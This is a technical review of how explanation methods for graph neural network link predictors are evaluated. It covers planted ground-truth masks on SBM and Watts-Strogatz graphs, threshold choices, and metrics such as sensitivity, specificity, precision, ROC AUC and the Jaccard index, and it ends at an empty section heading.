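The usual test would not reveal any of this. Of the 4,750 unlinked pairs in the ring of 100 nodes, 96% have no common neighbour. If the negative examples are a random sample of these pairs and each link loses only its own edge, counting common neighbours reaches an AUC of 0.98. If the negatives are all three or four steps apart, the AUC is 0.50, the same as guessing. If they are all three steps apart, it is 0.25, because the non-links tend to score higher than the links. The problem is even harder to detect in larger rings, since with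 1,000 nodes only 0.4% of unlinked pairs have a common neighbour.

Benchmarks built from real graphs have the same weakness. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) plots the number of common neighbours for the test pairs and finds that almost none of the randomly drawn negatives have any. *Towards Understanding Link Predictor Generalizability Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) avoids random negatives for this reason and uses HeaRT, a sampling scheme whose negatives resemble the links they are compared with. On a WS graph, the equivalent is to draw some of the negatives from pairs $K+1$ to $2K$ steps apart. Borile and colleagues do not say how they chose their negatives.

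A good score on nearby negatives would count against the triangle mask, whereas in most benchmarks a good score on hard negatives would be reassuring. A model that scores badly on them may be counting common neighbours, which the mask describes well. A model that scores well must be using something else, at least in part. With one-hot features, training can assign each node a position on the ring, and the model can then predict links from distance. Such a model is closer to the generator's actual rule, but the triangle mask is a worse description of how it works.

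### Edges that go missing from the mask

The mask has only two to four edges, so losing one is serious, and both rewiring and the train–test split remove edges. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a test link is an original ring edge. Each of its common neighbours survives only if two other edges stay in place, which has probability $0.9^2=0.81$. A link between nodes two steps apart starts with one common neighbour, so rewiring leaves 19% of these links with none, ignoring the rare triangles it creates by chance.

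If a tenth of the edges then go to the test set, each original edge is in the training graph with a probability of 0.81, and a common neighbour remains with a probability of about 0.66. The mask is empty for 34% of links between nodes two steps apart and 12% of links between adjacent nodes, which together make up 23% of the test links that follow the ring. Excluding rewired edges from the evaluation does not remove these cases, because the links are regular and have only lost their triangles.

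Wang, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *Neural Common Neighbor with Completion for Link Prediction*, observed this loss on Cora, a citation network that Borile and colleagues also used. Links had fewer common neighbours in a graph with only the training edges than in the full graph, and more links had none. To address this, they let a link predictor fill in the missing edges first. In an explainer test, that would add another model whose mistakes could affect the ground truth.

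The mask has to come from the training graph, after rewiring and the split. If the edge from 1 to 2 is missing from that graph, node 1 is no longer a common neighbour of 0 and 2, even though the edge from 0 to 1 is still there. A mask drawn from the original ring would mark the edge from 0 to 1 as important, and an explainer that correctly gave it a score of zero would be penalised.

Changing the generator can prevent part of the loss. In a common variant of the model, random shortcuts are added to the ring and no original edge moves. *The structure and function of complex networks*, a review of network models, gives its clustering coefficient as

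$$C=\frac{3(K-1)}{2(2K-1)+4K\beta(\beta+2)}$$

where $\beta$ is now the number of shortcuts per ring edge. For $K=2$ and $\beta=0.1$ this is 0.39, slightly above the 0.36 of the rewired graph. It is below 0.5 only because the shortcuts give nodes extra neighbours, since every original triangle is still there. With a tenth of the edges held out, the share of ring links with an empty mask falls from 23% to 11%.

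## From importance scores to sensitivity and specificity

To compare an explainer's scores with a yes-or-no mask, Borile and colleagues choose a threshold and mark every edge that scores above it as important. For each test link, every edge then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix.

| | Important in the mask | Unimportant in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the explainer | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
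| Not marked | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The two rates follow from the counts:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, because an explainer that marks every edge has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and one that marks none has the reverse. Borile and colleagues calculate both rates for every link in the test set except the chance links, and report the distribution of each.

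### Which edges to count

Borile and colleagues define the mask over all edges of the graph, but they do not say whether edges outside the computation graph enter the counts. Those edges cannot influence the prediction, and including them distorts both rates. For the link from 0 to 1 in the ring of 100 nodes with $K=2$, 14 of the other 199 edges belong to the two-layer computation graph, and 4 of those 14 are in the mask. An explainer that marks all 14 does not separate the mask from the rest of the computation graph, and its specificity there is 0 out of 10. Over the whole ring, its specificity is 185 out of 195, or 95%.

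In the SBM example, the distortion affects sensitivity, because only about 150 of the mask's 245 edges are in the computation graph. An explainer that found every important edge the model could use would have a sensitivity of only 61% when measured over the whole graph.

The boundary of the computation graph also needs care. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) includes every edge between nodes within reach of the target. For the link from 0 to 1, this adds two edges, from −4 to −3 and from 4 to 5. An explainer gets these right automatically, because their messages would need a third layer to arrive. Two edges hardly matter, but in a dense graph the outermost nodes have many edges between them.

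### Where to put the threshold

Borile and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.5 for GNNExplainer and 0 for the three methods with signed scores. Alternatively, they suggest taking the best threshold from the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) across all thresholds. They do not define "best", but a common choice is the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

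Both fixed thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. GNNExplainer's mask values depend on the strength of its size penalty, so a stronger penalty can push important edges below 0.5 even if they still rank above all the others. With a threshold of 0, an edge with a score of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a score of 0.16. The "hard" threshold in PyTorch Geometric (PyG) sets values below the threshold to 0 and all others to 1, so a threshold of 0 would also mark edges that had no effect as important.

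The ROC optimum avoids these problems but uses the ground truth to choose the threshold. Choosing a separate threshold for each link makes even random scores look good. For example, the link from 0 to 2 in the ring has 16 edges in its computation graph, 2 of them important. The sensitivity and specificity of random scores there add up to 1 on average with a fixed threshold, but to about 1.38 with the best threshold for each link. Choosing one threshold on some of the links and applying it to the rest removes this advantage.

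### Evidence against a link

In the five-node example, the edge to *x* supports the link between *a* and *b* (Integrated Gradients score +0.16), the edge to *y* counts against it (−0.16), and the edge to *z* is neutral (0). Whether the edge to *y* is "important" depends on whether the word means supporting the link or affecting the prediction, which this edge does almost as much as the edge to *x*.

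Marking only positive scores selects *x*, while marking all nonzero scores selects both *x* and *y*. Each rule makes no mistakes under one definition of importance and one mistake under the other.

| Definition of important | Rule for marking | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the link (*x*) | Score above zero | 1/1 | 2/2 |
| Supports the link (*x*) | Absolute value above zero | 1/1 | 1/2 |
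| Affects the prediction (*x*, *y*) | Score above zero | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| Affects the prediction (*x*, *y*) | Absolute value above zero | 2/2 | 1/1 |

A threshold of zero also leaves both the harmful edge and the neutral edge unmarked, so signed scores lose their advantage over GNNExplainer's mask on this graph.

For SBM graphs, zero is still the threshold that fits the mask. An edge from an endpoint to the other block is evidence that the endpoint belongs to that block, so a model that infers the blocks should count the edge against a link within the first block. The mask labels this edge unimportant, so taking absolute values would turn a correct negative score into a false positive. This problem does not occur with the one-layer model that counts common neighbours in a WS graph, because no edge lowers that model's score.

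The 2025 white-box benchmark by Nerini and colleagues instead requires every important edge to have a larger absolute score than every unimportant one. It counts an edge as important only if the edge belongs to a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction. Their model labels a node by the majority of its neighbours, so an edge from a neighbour in the minority never belongs to such a set. An explainer that gives this edge a large negative score describes the model correctly but can still violate the requirement. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) tests a similar network, which predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. There the gradient gives no negative scores to edges from non-red nodes, and the paper treats this as correct.

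### Two confusion matrices

Mask size affects the rates as much as the explainer's quality does. In the table below, the left-hand case resembles an SBM graph, with 60 important edges out of 100, and the right-hand case resembles a WS graph, with 4 out of 24.

| | 60 of 100 important | 4 of 24 important |
|---|---|---|
| Edges marked | 12 | 6 |
| True positives | 11 | 3 |
| False negatives | 49 | 1 |
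| False positives | 1 | 3 |
| True negatives | 39 | 17 |
| Sensitivity | 18% | 75% |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 85% |
| Precision | 92% | 50% |

By sensitivity alone, the left-hand explainer fails and the right-hand one does well. But the left-hand explainer marked only 12 edges, so it could not have found more than 12 of the 60. In general, if an explainer marks $m$ edges and $P$ are important,

$$\text{sensitivity}\le \min\!\left(1,\frac{m}{P}\right)$$

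On the left, sensitivity can be at most 20%, and the explainer reached 18%. On the right, sensitivity can reach 100%, but the explainer marks six edges and only four are important, so at least two are false positives and specificity can be at most 90%.

An explainer that marks $m$ of $n$ edges at random provides a baseline. On average, it finds a share $m/n$ of the important edges and leaves a share $1-m/n$ of the unimportant ones unmarked. This gives 12% and 88% on the left, and 25% and 75% on the right. PyG includes a dummy explainer that returns random explanations, so researchers can measure this baseline with little extra work.

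Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is therefore zero for random marking, whatever the sizes. It is 0.16 on the left and 0.60 on the right. A perfect choice of the same number of edges would have given 0.20 and 0.90. The left-hand explainer therefore achieved 79% of its possible score and the right-hand one 67%, so the left-hand explainer came closer to its maximum despite its lower sensitivity.

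### What precision adds

Precision is the share of marked edges that are important, $TP/(TP+FP)$. If edges are marked at random, precision equals the share of important edges in the graph, here 60% and 17%. The left-hand explainer marked few edges, but 92% of them were important, which its low sensitivity does not show.

Borile and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity together completely describe the quality of an attribution, but the reader also needs to know how many edges are important and how many are not. With those totals, the four counts follow from the two rates; without them, precision is unknown. Suppose the right-hand explainer keeps its sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 85%, but the graph has 200 unimportant edges instead of 20. It would then mark 30 unimportant edges along with the 3 important ones, and its precision would fall from 50% to 9%.

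Accuracy, the share of all edges classified correctly, is a poor substitute for sensitivity and specificity. On the right it is 20/24, or 83%, and an explainer that marked no edges would score the same. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.basic* includes accuracy, precision, recall (another name for sensitivity), ROC AUC and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lacks specificity, so anyone repeating the procedure of Borile and colleagues has to add it.

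Overall sensitivity also depends on how a study combines its test links. The mean of the two sensitivities in the table is 47%, but pooling the counts gives 14 out of 64, or 22%, because the larger mask contributes most of the edges. Borile and colleagues compute one value per link, which gives every link the same weight and shows the spread. Some of that spread comes from the size of the masks, since a WS link with two important edges can only have a sensitivity of 0, 50% or 100%. Nearby links also share much of their computation graphs, so the values are not independent and their distribution cannot serve as a confidence interval.

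### Scoring the ranking

Several measures avoid a fixed threshold by scoring the whole ranking. ROC AUC, which is used in link prediction to measure how well scores separate links from non-links, here measures how well they separate important from unimportant edges within one explanation. Precision-recall AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random scores give a ROC AUC of about 0.5, but a precision-recall AUC about equal to the share of edges that are important.

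ROC AUC and precision-recall AUC can differ widely when few edges are important. Suppose a graph has 6 important edges and 300 unimportant ones, and an explainer ranks 6 unimportant edges first, then all 6 important ones, then the rest. Each important edge ranks above 294 of the 300 unimportant edges, so the ROC AUC is 0.98, even though none of the top six edges is important. Precision rises from 1/7 at the first important edge to 6/12 at the last. Its average over the six important edges, a standard estimate of the precision-recall AUC, is 0.35.

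*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) measured this gap for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, whose planted houses have six edges each, and Tree-Cycles, which attaches six-node cycles to a tree. The last two columns give recall when the explanation contains the 6 or the 20 highest-scoring edges.

| Node explained | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC | Recall, 6 edges | Recall, 20 edges |
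|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Middle of a house | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Bottom of a house | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cycle | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

GNNExplainer's six best edges included only about four of the six correct ones for the top nodes and about three for the middle nodes, even though its ROC AUC suggests that it had almost solved the task for both. Himmelhuber and colleagues explain that the many true negatives keep the false positive rate low. Nerini and colleagues give the same reason for reporting both areas in their white-box benchmark. On one of their sparse random graphs, the false positive rate stayed near zero for all explainers at any threshold above 0, while precision varied with the threshold.

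Class imbalance is a serious problem for the WS mask, especially if the count includes edges outside the computation graph. It is less of a problem in the SBM example. Random scores there have a precision of about 0.8 within the computation graph, so a precision-recall AUC of 0.85 would be a weak result.

### When the threshold gives away the answer

The limit of six edges matches the size of the planted motifs, as in the original evaluation by Ying and colleagues. Himmelhuber and colleagues call this a leak, and the table shows how much depends on the limit. With 20 edges, recall for the top nodes rises to 0.98, but at most six of the 20 can be correct, so precision cannot exceed 0.30. (Their text describes false negatives as edges in the explanation but not in the ground truth, which are in fact false positives. The value of 0.98 must be recall in the usual sense, given that limit on precision.)

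Limiting the size of an explanation can also change the prediction it was meant to explain. With a limit of six edges, the network gave a different label for 66% of the top nodes when it received only the explanation. Across all of BA-Shapes, the figure for GNNExplainer was 19%. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend checking for these label changes and choosing the size by a search on a test set. The search still needs ground truth for some examples, but it no longer gives the explainer the exact size of each answer.

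### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index compares the marked edges with the mask directly and ignores true negatives:

$$J=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

The Jaccard index $J$ is 11/61, or 0.18, for the left-hand matrix above and 3/7, or 0.43, for the right-hand one. It ranks explanations in the same order as F1, since $F_1=2J/(1+J)$. Adding unimportant, unmarked edges from outside the computation graph does not change $J$.

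Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, use it for what they call graph explanation accuracy. If a prediction has several equally valid explanations, they compute the index against each and keep the highest value:

$$\text{GEA}=\max_{M^g\in\zeta} J(M^g,M^p)$$

where $M^p$ is the explainer's mask and $\zeta$ is the set of valid ground-truth masks. They developed it alongside a generator of synthetic graphs called ShapeGGen, but it could also help with the redundant edges of an SBM. Suppose any three of an endpoint's ten same-block edges are enough to identify its block. An explainer that marks three of them gets 0.3 against a mask of all ten, and 1 if every set of three counts as valid. The second score is fairer but easier to reach by luck. If the endpoint has one further edge, to the other block, three edges picked at random from the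 11 form a valid set 73% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues keep the top 25% of edges for every explainer. This treats the explainers equally, but it limits the scores they can reach, and the limit depends on the graph. In the SBM example, a quarter of the 190 edges in the computation graph is about 48, so neither sensitivity nor the Jaccard index can exceed 0.32. For the WS link from 0 to 2, a quarter of 16 edges is 4, and only 2 edges are important, so the Jaccard index cannot exceed 0.5.

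### Metrics in recent work

No single metric has become standard. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) uses the Jaccard index as its main measure and ROC AUC for comparison with earlier work. It scores nodes instead of edges and marks exactly as many nodes as the true motif contains. This makes a score of 1 possible for every graph and makes precision equal to recall. It also leaks the motif's size again, although every explainer in the comparison gets the same information.

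Groß and colleagues test GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients on BA-2Motif, where each graph contains either a house or a cycle. GNNExplainer scores higher on the Jaccard index (0.57 to 0.54) but lower on ROC AUC (0.82 to 0.89). The Jaccard gap is much smaller than the standard deviations over five training runs (0.14 and 0.12), so it does not justify preferring GNNExplainer.

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) keeps a threshold and tests how much changing it affects the results. Lowering it by 0.1 reduced one model's accuracy on BA-2Motif from 0.33 to 0.26 but hardly changed the results on two other datasets. The paper reports no statistically significant differences, but with a standard deviation of 0.12 over ten splits, the test could easily have missed a real one.

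ROC AUC remains common. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) combines it with measures of conciseness and faithfulness to the model, and notes that it is only as reliable as the ground truth. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows its limits in a related task, predicting which connections inside a neural network form a known circuit. The median circuit contains 5.7% of the edges. Removing message passing from the predictor lowered the median ROC AUC only from 0.946 to 0.926, which on its own would make message passing look almost irrelevant. Precision and recall dropped much further, with precision falling to 0.381 and recall to 0.300.

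ROC AUC and sensitivity are both undefined if no edge is important. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) handle this case separately in *B-XAIC Dataset*. In one of their tasks, a network has to detect boron in a molecule, and 98% of the molecules contain none. A good explainer should treat all parts of such a molecule alike, so Proszewska and colleagues score it 1 if its values contain no statistical outliers and 0 otherwise. A WS test could treat links with an empty mask the same way, since leaving them out would hide any edges that an explainer wrongly marked there.

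## What four explainers scored on the two graph families

Borile and colleagues generated one SBM graph and one WS graph and trained link predictors on each, with one-hot node identities as the only features. They used two encoders (VGAE and GIN), two decoders (inner product and cosine similarity) and four explainers, giving 16 combinations per graph. They repeated the training and the explanation of the held-out links with different random seeds.

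The paper plots its results but gives no averages, and the plots cover only some of the combinations. One set of plots compares all four explainers on a GIN, and another compares the two decoders using only Integrated Gradients.

The paper does not report the block sizes, link probabilities, ring parameters, number of nodes in either graph, or AUCs of the models trained on them. It links to the source code, which may contain the settings. Readers cannot work out from the paper alone how large the masks were, whether the blocks were detectable, or how close the models came to the best possible AUC.

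### Few marked edges, many correct ones

On the SBM graph, GNNExplainer had the best specificity of the four explainers but poor sensitivity. On the WS graph, it performed about as well as the others. Borile and colleagues rank Integrated Gradients first over all their experiments, including those on real networks, and call Deconvolution a good alternative.

GNNExplainer's size penalty can produce the sparse masks behind its poor sensitivity. Suppose ten same-block edges support a link, and each adds 1 to the link's score before the sigmoid. The predicted probability is 0.5 with none of them, 0.95 with three and 0.99995 with all ten. GNNExplainer minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability plus a penalty for every edge it keeps. If the penalty is 0.05 per edge, keeping the third edge improves the total because it lowers the first term by 0.078. Keeping the fourth makes the total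 worse because it lowers that term by only 0.030. The best binary mask therefore has three edges and a sensitivity of 30%, with no false positives.

The result depends heavily on the penalty per edge. At 0.005, the best mask has five edges. Allowing mask values between 0 and 1 strengthens this dependence, because the loss here depends only on their sum, and the best sum is 2.9 for the higher penalty and 5.3 for the lower. If training spread the sum evenly over the ten edges, each would get 0.29 or 0.53. With a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity would then be 0% for the higher penalty and 100% for the lower. GNNExplainer's other penalty, which pushes values towards 0 or 1, works against such even spreads. Borile and colleagues warn that GNNExplainer's output depends strongly on its settings.

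*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* supports this account. It proves that, for simple networks, GNNExplainer without the penalties keeps every edge that consistently raises the prediction, even if the edge is redundant. In a test with a one-layer network and a very small size penalty, GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to the set of edges with positive gradients (average cosine similarity 0.998).

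### Is the explainer or the mask at fault?

GNNExplainer can fully achieve its goal of finding a few edges that sustain the prediction and still score badly against a mask that includes every supporting edge. The same conflict exists in BA-Shapes, where Himmelhuber and colleagues found that the triangle or the square from a house led to the correct label nearly as often as the whole house. They propose using the most compact motif that makes the GNN's prediction as certain as possible as the ground truth. In the example with ten equivalent edges, that motif would not be unique, since there are 120 ways to choose three of them.

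But a small sufficient set can also mislead. If a user deleted the three edges that GNNExplainer marked, the probability would stay at 0.999 because of the other seven. Someone who thought those three edges were the full reason for the link would expect the probability to fall.

There is also some evidence that GNNExplainer does poorly on link prediction even when mask size cannot be the cause. *Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) used synthetic graphs in which $K$ neighbours of each endpoint are the correct explanation, and took GNNExplainer's top $K$. GNNExplainer still did poorly, although it returned the right number of neighbours. The paper concludes that explainers designed for node classification do not transfer easily to link prediction. This evidence is limited because the paper was proposing a competing method, and the network that GNNExplainer was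 explaining may not have relied on the planted neighbours.

The SBM result is therefore weak evidence against GNNExplainer. GNNExplainer's high specificity is equally weak evidence in its favour, because an explainer can achieve high specificity by marking few edges, and the paper does not report precision.

The thresholds may have widened the gap. A signed method with a threshold of 0 finds a redundant edge if it gives the edge even a slightly positive score, whereas GNNExplainer has to give the edge a mask value above 0.5. The paper doesn't say whether the plots use these fixed thresholds or the best ones from the ROC curve.

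### One triangle in a WS graph

The paper illustrates the WS experiment with a single missing link, predicted by a GIN, that should exist because it closes a triangle. Integrated Gradients and Deconvolution explained the prediction well, but LRP failed to identify the important edges. GNNExplainer marked most of the computation graph as important, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it returns sparse masks.

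The two-layer model of plain sums from the WS section shows how this could happen. For the link from 0 to 2 in the ring with $K=2$, the score is 25 when the link itself is left out. Deleting one of the 16 edges in the computation graph has these effects:

| Edges | Fall in the score | In the triangle mask? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, 1 to 2 | 19 | Yes |
| −1 to 0, −1 to 1, 1 to 3, 2 to 3 | 6 or 7 | No |
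| −2 to 0, −2 to −1, 2 to 4, 3 to 4 | 1 or 2 | No |
| The other six | 0 | No |

Ten of the 16 edges raise the score, so GNNExplainer with a weak size penalty would keep all ten. Its sensitivity would be 100%, but its specificity would be only 6/14, or 43%. Integrated Gradients would also give all ten a positive score, so with a threshold of 0 it would get the same two rates. In a picture that shades edges by their scores, GNNExplainer's mask would look almost uniform. The two triangle edges would stand out for Integrated Gradients, so its explanation could look good despite its low specificity.

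The paper does not explain why LRP failed. On the five-node graph, LRP agreed with Integrated Gradients, so it does not fail on every link predictor. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* notes that for a single linear layer, LRP without the stabilizing $\varepsilon$, Integrated Gradients and edge deletion all give the same scores. The trained GIN's ReLUs, depth or constant terms could each have caused the difference, but one example is not enough to tell which did.

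### Replacing the inner product with cosine similarity

When Borile and colleagues kept the encoder but replaced the inner product with cosine similarity, explanation quality dropped drastically. They plot this for Integrated Gradients and report similar results for the other explainers. In the caption they call the two models GCNs, presumably meaning the VGAE, since its encoder uses graph convolutions. They do not say which graph family the plot comes from.

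They blame the normalization in the cosine, which tends to produce scores close to zero. The gradients show why. Let $\hat z$ be a vector $z$ scaled to length 1, and $\theta$ the angle between $z_i$ and $z_j$. Then

$$\nabla_{z_i}(z_i\cdot z_j)=z_j,\qquad \nabla_{z_i}\cos\theta=\frac{\hat z_j-\cos\theta\,\hat z_i}{\lVert z_i\rVert}$$

Making $z_i$ longer does not change the angle, so the gradient of the cosine has no component along $z_i$. The gradient's length is $\sin\theta/\lVert z_i\rVert$, which approaches zero as the two vectors line up, which is also when the model assigns the highest confidence to a link.

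Small scores alone would not ruin the evaluation, because dividing every score by 1,000 changes neither their signs nor their order. The sigmoid after an inner product also shrinks gradients, with a slope of only about 0.00005 at a probability of 0.99995. The cosine also changes which edges count as evidence, which matters more than the size of the scores. If the encoder adds up a node's own features and those of its neighbours, multiplying each term of the sum by the cosine's gradient gives contributions that add up to zero, so any positive contribution must be offset by negative ones.

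This is a serious problem for the SBM mask, which marks all same-block edges as important. Suppose training has given all nodes in a block vectors that point in the same direction. The cosine between any two of them is 1 and stays 1 if one of their same-block edges is deleted, so the correct importance score for each such edge is zero. With the inner product, each deletion shortens a vector and lowers the product. The poor result under cosine would then come from the mask, because these edges matter less to the model.

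The triangle mask can remain valid after the change. In the one-layer model that counts common neighbours, the cosine for the link from 0 to 2 is 0.25. Deleting either triangle edge lowers it to 0, and deleting any other edge at the endpoints raises it to 0.29, so a signed explainer with a threshold of 0 would still separate the two groups of edges perfectly.

Masking creates a second problem, which affects GNNExplainer most. Borile and colleagues observe that nodes can become more similar as information is removed, so the search can end with an empty subgraph and all features masked. The effect is clearest in an encoder with constant terms. If GNNExplainer masks all edges and features, both nodes get the same vector, made up only of those constants. Their cosine is then 1, the highest possible value, and the size penalty is zero, so keeping any edge or feature cannot improve the objective.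 Integrated Gradients has the same problem if its walk starts from this empty input. The cosine starts at 1 and cannot rise, so by completeness the scores for even a confidently predicted link add up to zero or less.

Later evidence suggests that cosine similarity does not defeat every explainer. Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*, explained the cosine between node vectors from two-layer GCNs on real graphs, using thresholds of 0.5 for GNNExplainer and 0 for the gradient methods. They recomputed the cosine twice, once with only the edges at or above the threshold and once with only those below it. These are the average changes on Cora, for vectors trained with a graph auto-encoder:

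| Explainer | Edges at or above the threshold | Edges below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | +0.133 | +0.019 |
| Plain gradient | +0.118 | −0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.279 | −0.067 |

In most experiments, the gradient methods separated edges that raise the cosine similarity from edges that lower it, and GNNExplainer did not. Exceptions included one training method on a graph of film actors, where both groups of edges lowered the similarity on average.

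However, Daza and colleagues multiplied each remaining edge by its explanation score rather than only deleting edges, so edges with scores below 0 had negative weights, which no edge in the original graph had. Their graphs also had no planted mask. The results suggest that Integrated Gradients can describe a cosine model reasonably well, which is consistent with the mask causing part of the drop in the 2023 study.

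### One model is not enough

If changing one formula at the end of a network can alter the scores this much, a comparison on a single model cannot rank explainers in general. Borile and colleagues compared the four explainers on a GIN and do not state which decoder they used. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* cites earlier work that found GINs substantially harder to explain than GCNs, and notes that comparisons on different models and tasks give conflicting results about which methods work best. The encoder also affects whether edges matter at all. On Cora, Borile and colleagues found that ordering edges by importance gave almost no advantage over a random order for the VGAE but clearly helped for the GIN.

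The test is also limited by using only one graph per family. Repeating it with new seeds shows how much chance in training affects the result, but not whether the ranking would change with less distinct blocks or more rewiring. A stronger test would vary the graph settings and compare the explainers separately for each encoder and decoder.

Nobody appears to have run that test or repeated the original SBM and WS experiment since 2023. Panisson and Perotti, who co-wrote the original study, have since worked on benchmarks with other standards of correctness. Panisson co-wrote the 2025 white-box benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, in which explainers often marked unimportant edges as important. Perotti co-wrote the 2026 framework by Nerini and colleagues, which needs no ground truth.

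The 2026 framework partially checks the ranking by testing the same four explainers on GNNs that classify links. One of its measures is the share of steps at which deleting edges in the explainer's order lowers the model's output more than deleting them in random order. Integrated Gradients scored 0.84, Deconvolution 0.81, LRP 0.58 and GNNExplainer 0.54, compared with about 0.5 for a random order. The standard deviations are around 0.2, so the gap between the first two means little. Like the 2023 study, the framework places Integrated Gradients and Deconvolution ahead, but it uses different graphs and architectures and does not test the sensitivity and specificity results.

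## Whether the trained model follows the planted rule

The masks for SBM and WS graphs reflect the rule that generated the data. They also reflect how the model predicts only if the model has learned that rule, which Borile and colleagues assume. Under that assumption, any mismatch between explanation and mask is the explainer's error. But if the model works in some other way, an explanation may describe it correctly and still not match the mask. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a weak model may predict on an entirely different basis even where only one planted explanation leads to the right label. The planted explanation then cannot be used to judge explainers of that model.

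### What a high or low score can mean

| | Explainer describes the model correctly | Explainer describes the model wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the planted edges | High score | Usually a low score |
| Model uses something else | Low score | Low score, or a high one by accident |

Three of the four cells have low scores, and doubt about whether the model follows the planted rule makes those scores weaker evidence of a bad explainer. Suppose a good explainer scores high 90% of the time if the model follows the rule and 10% of the time if it doesn't, while a bad explainer scores high 20% of the time either way. If the model certainly follows the rule, a low score is eight times as likely from a bad explainer as from a good one (80% against 10%). If there is a 30% chance that it doesn't, a low score is only 2.4 times as likely from a bad explainer (80% against 34%). The same doubt has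 less effect on high scores, which go from being 4.5 times as likely from a good explainer as from a bad one to 3.3 times as likely.

That calculation assumes that a bad explainer scores high only by luck, but some explainers may find planted motifs whatever the model does. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, built a dataset called MixMotif to test this. The motif in each graph determines the label, and a setting γ controls how closely the type of motif is tied to the type of random graph around it. The surroundings reveal nothing about the label at γ = 0 and a good deal at γ = 0.7. Zhao et al. trained one network at each setting and explained both with PGExplainer, which learns to predict an edge mask from the node vectors. PGExplainer highlighted the motif both times, so it would have scored well against the planted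 mask even on the network trained with biased data. However, nobody knows the correct explanation for that network, which may still have used the motif along with the surroundings.

### Pitfalls in planted explanations

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several ways the planted answer can differ from the model's reasoning. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review of explanation methods, summarizes them.

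A network can tell two motifs apart by recognizing only one of them and predicting the other by default. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on BA-2Motifs, a dataset whose motifs are houses and cycles. After training, it replaces the neural networks inside each GNN layer with decision trees, which makes the rule readable. The model predicts a house if it recognizes at least five nodes as part of one, and a cycle otherwise, and it classifies every graph correctly. The explanation for a house covers the whole house, but the explanation for a cycle gives high importance to only one of the cycle's nodes, because the model does not check for cycles. An explainer that left the cycle unmarked would therefore be marked wrong against the ground-truth mask even though it described the model correctly.

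In a smaller example from Funke and colleagues, a model adds up the features of four nodes and outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero. The output is still 1 when all four features are set to zero, so an empty explanation preserves a prediction of 1.

The planted pattern may also contain more evidence than the model needs. In Tree-Cycles, apart from the root, only nodes in a cycle have exactly two neighbours. The model of Müller and colleagues learned to recognize cycle nodes by their degree-2 neighbours, which takes two layers. With two layers, only four of the six edges in a node's cycle can influence its prediction, but the planted mask marks all six. An explainer that found all four would therefore reach a sensitivity of only 67%, even though the model's accuracy is 100%.

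Himmelhuber and colleagues measured how much a planted house helps a three-layer GCN make predictions on BA-Shapes. They gave the network different parts of the graph and calculated the entropy (uncertainty) of its prediction for each.

| Input to the network | Top node | Middle node | Bottom node |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The whole computation graph | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
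| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

For top nodes, the network's predictions are almost as uncertain with the house as with the node alone. For middle nodes, they are slightly less uncertain with the whole computation graph than with the house. The house is clearly better than both alternatives only for bottom nodes. Training included no isolated houses, so some of the uncertainty may come from the unfamiliar input.

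A third pitfall is that the correct explanation may be trivial to find. *GraphFramEx* (2022) compared published explainers with simple baselines on the usual synthetic datasets. One baseline was PageRank, which scores nodes by how often a random walk visits them. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, the baselines, which don't use the model at all, almost always outperformed the explainers.

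The triangle mask for WS graphs has this weakness too. In the ring with $K=2$, an explainer could ignore the model and mark every edge that touches either endpoint of the test link. For the link from 0 to 2, it would mark both important edges and 4 of the 14 unimportant ones in the two-layer computation graph, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 71%. For the link from 0 to 1, the figures are 100% and 80%. An explainer has to beat this baseline before its score is evidence that it can identify the edges a model uses.

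Finally, the model may be weak, or its architecture may not suit the rule. *GraphFramEx* found that explainers score lower when the model's prediction is wrong, as one would expect if the model had not used the planted evidence in those cases. The two-layer GNN, for example, is a poor fit for a WS graph because the graph's score also depends on longer walks.

### Infection, communities and negative evidence

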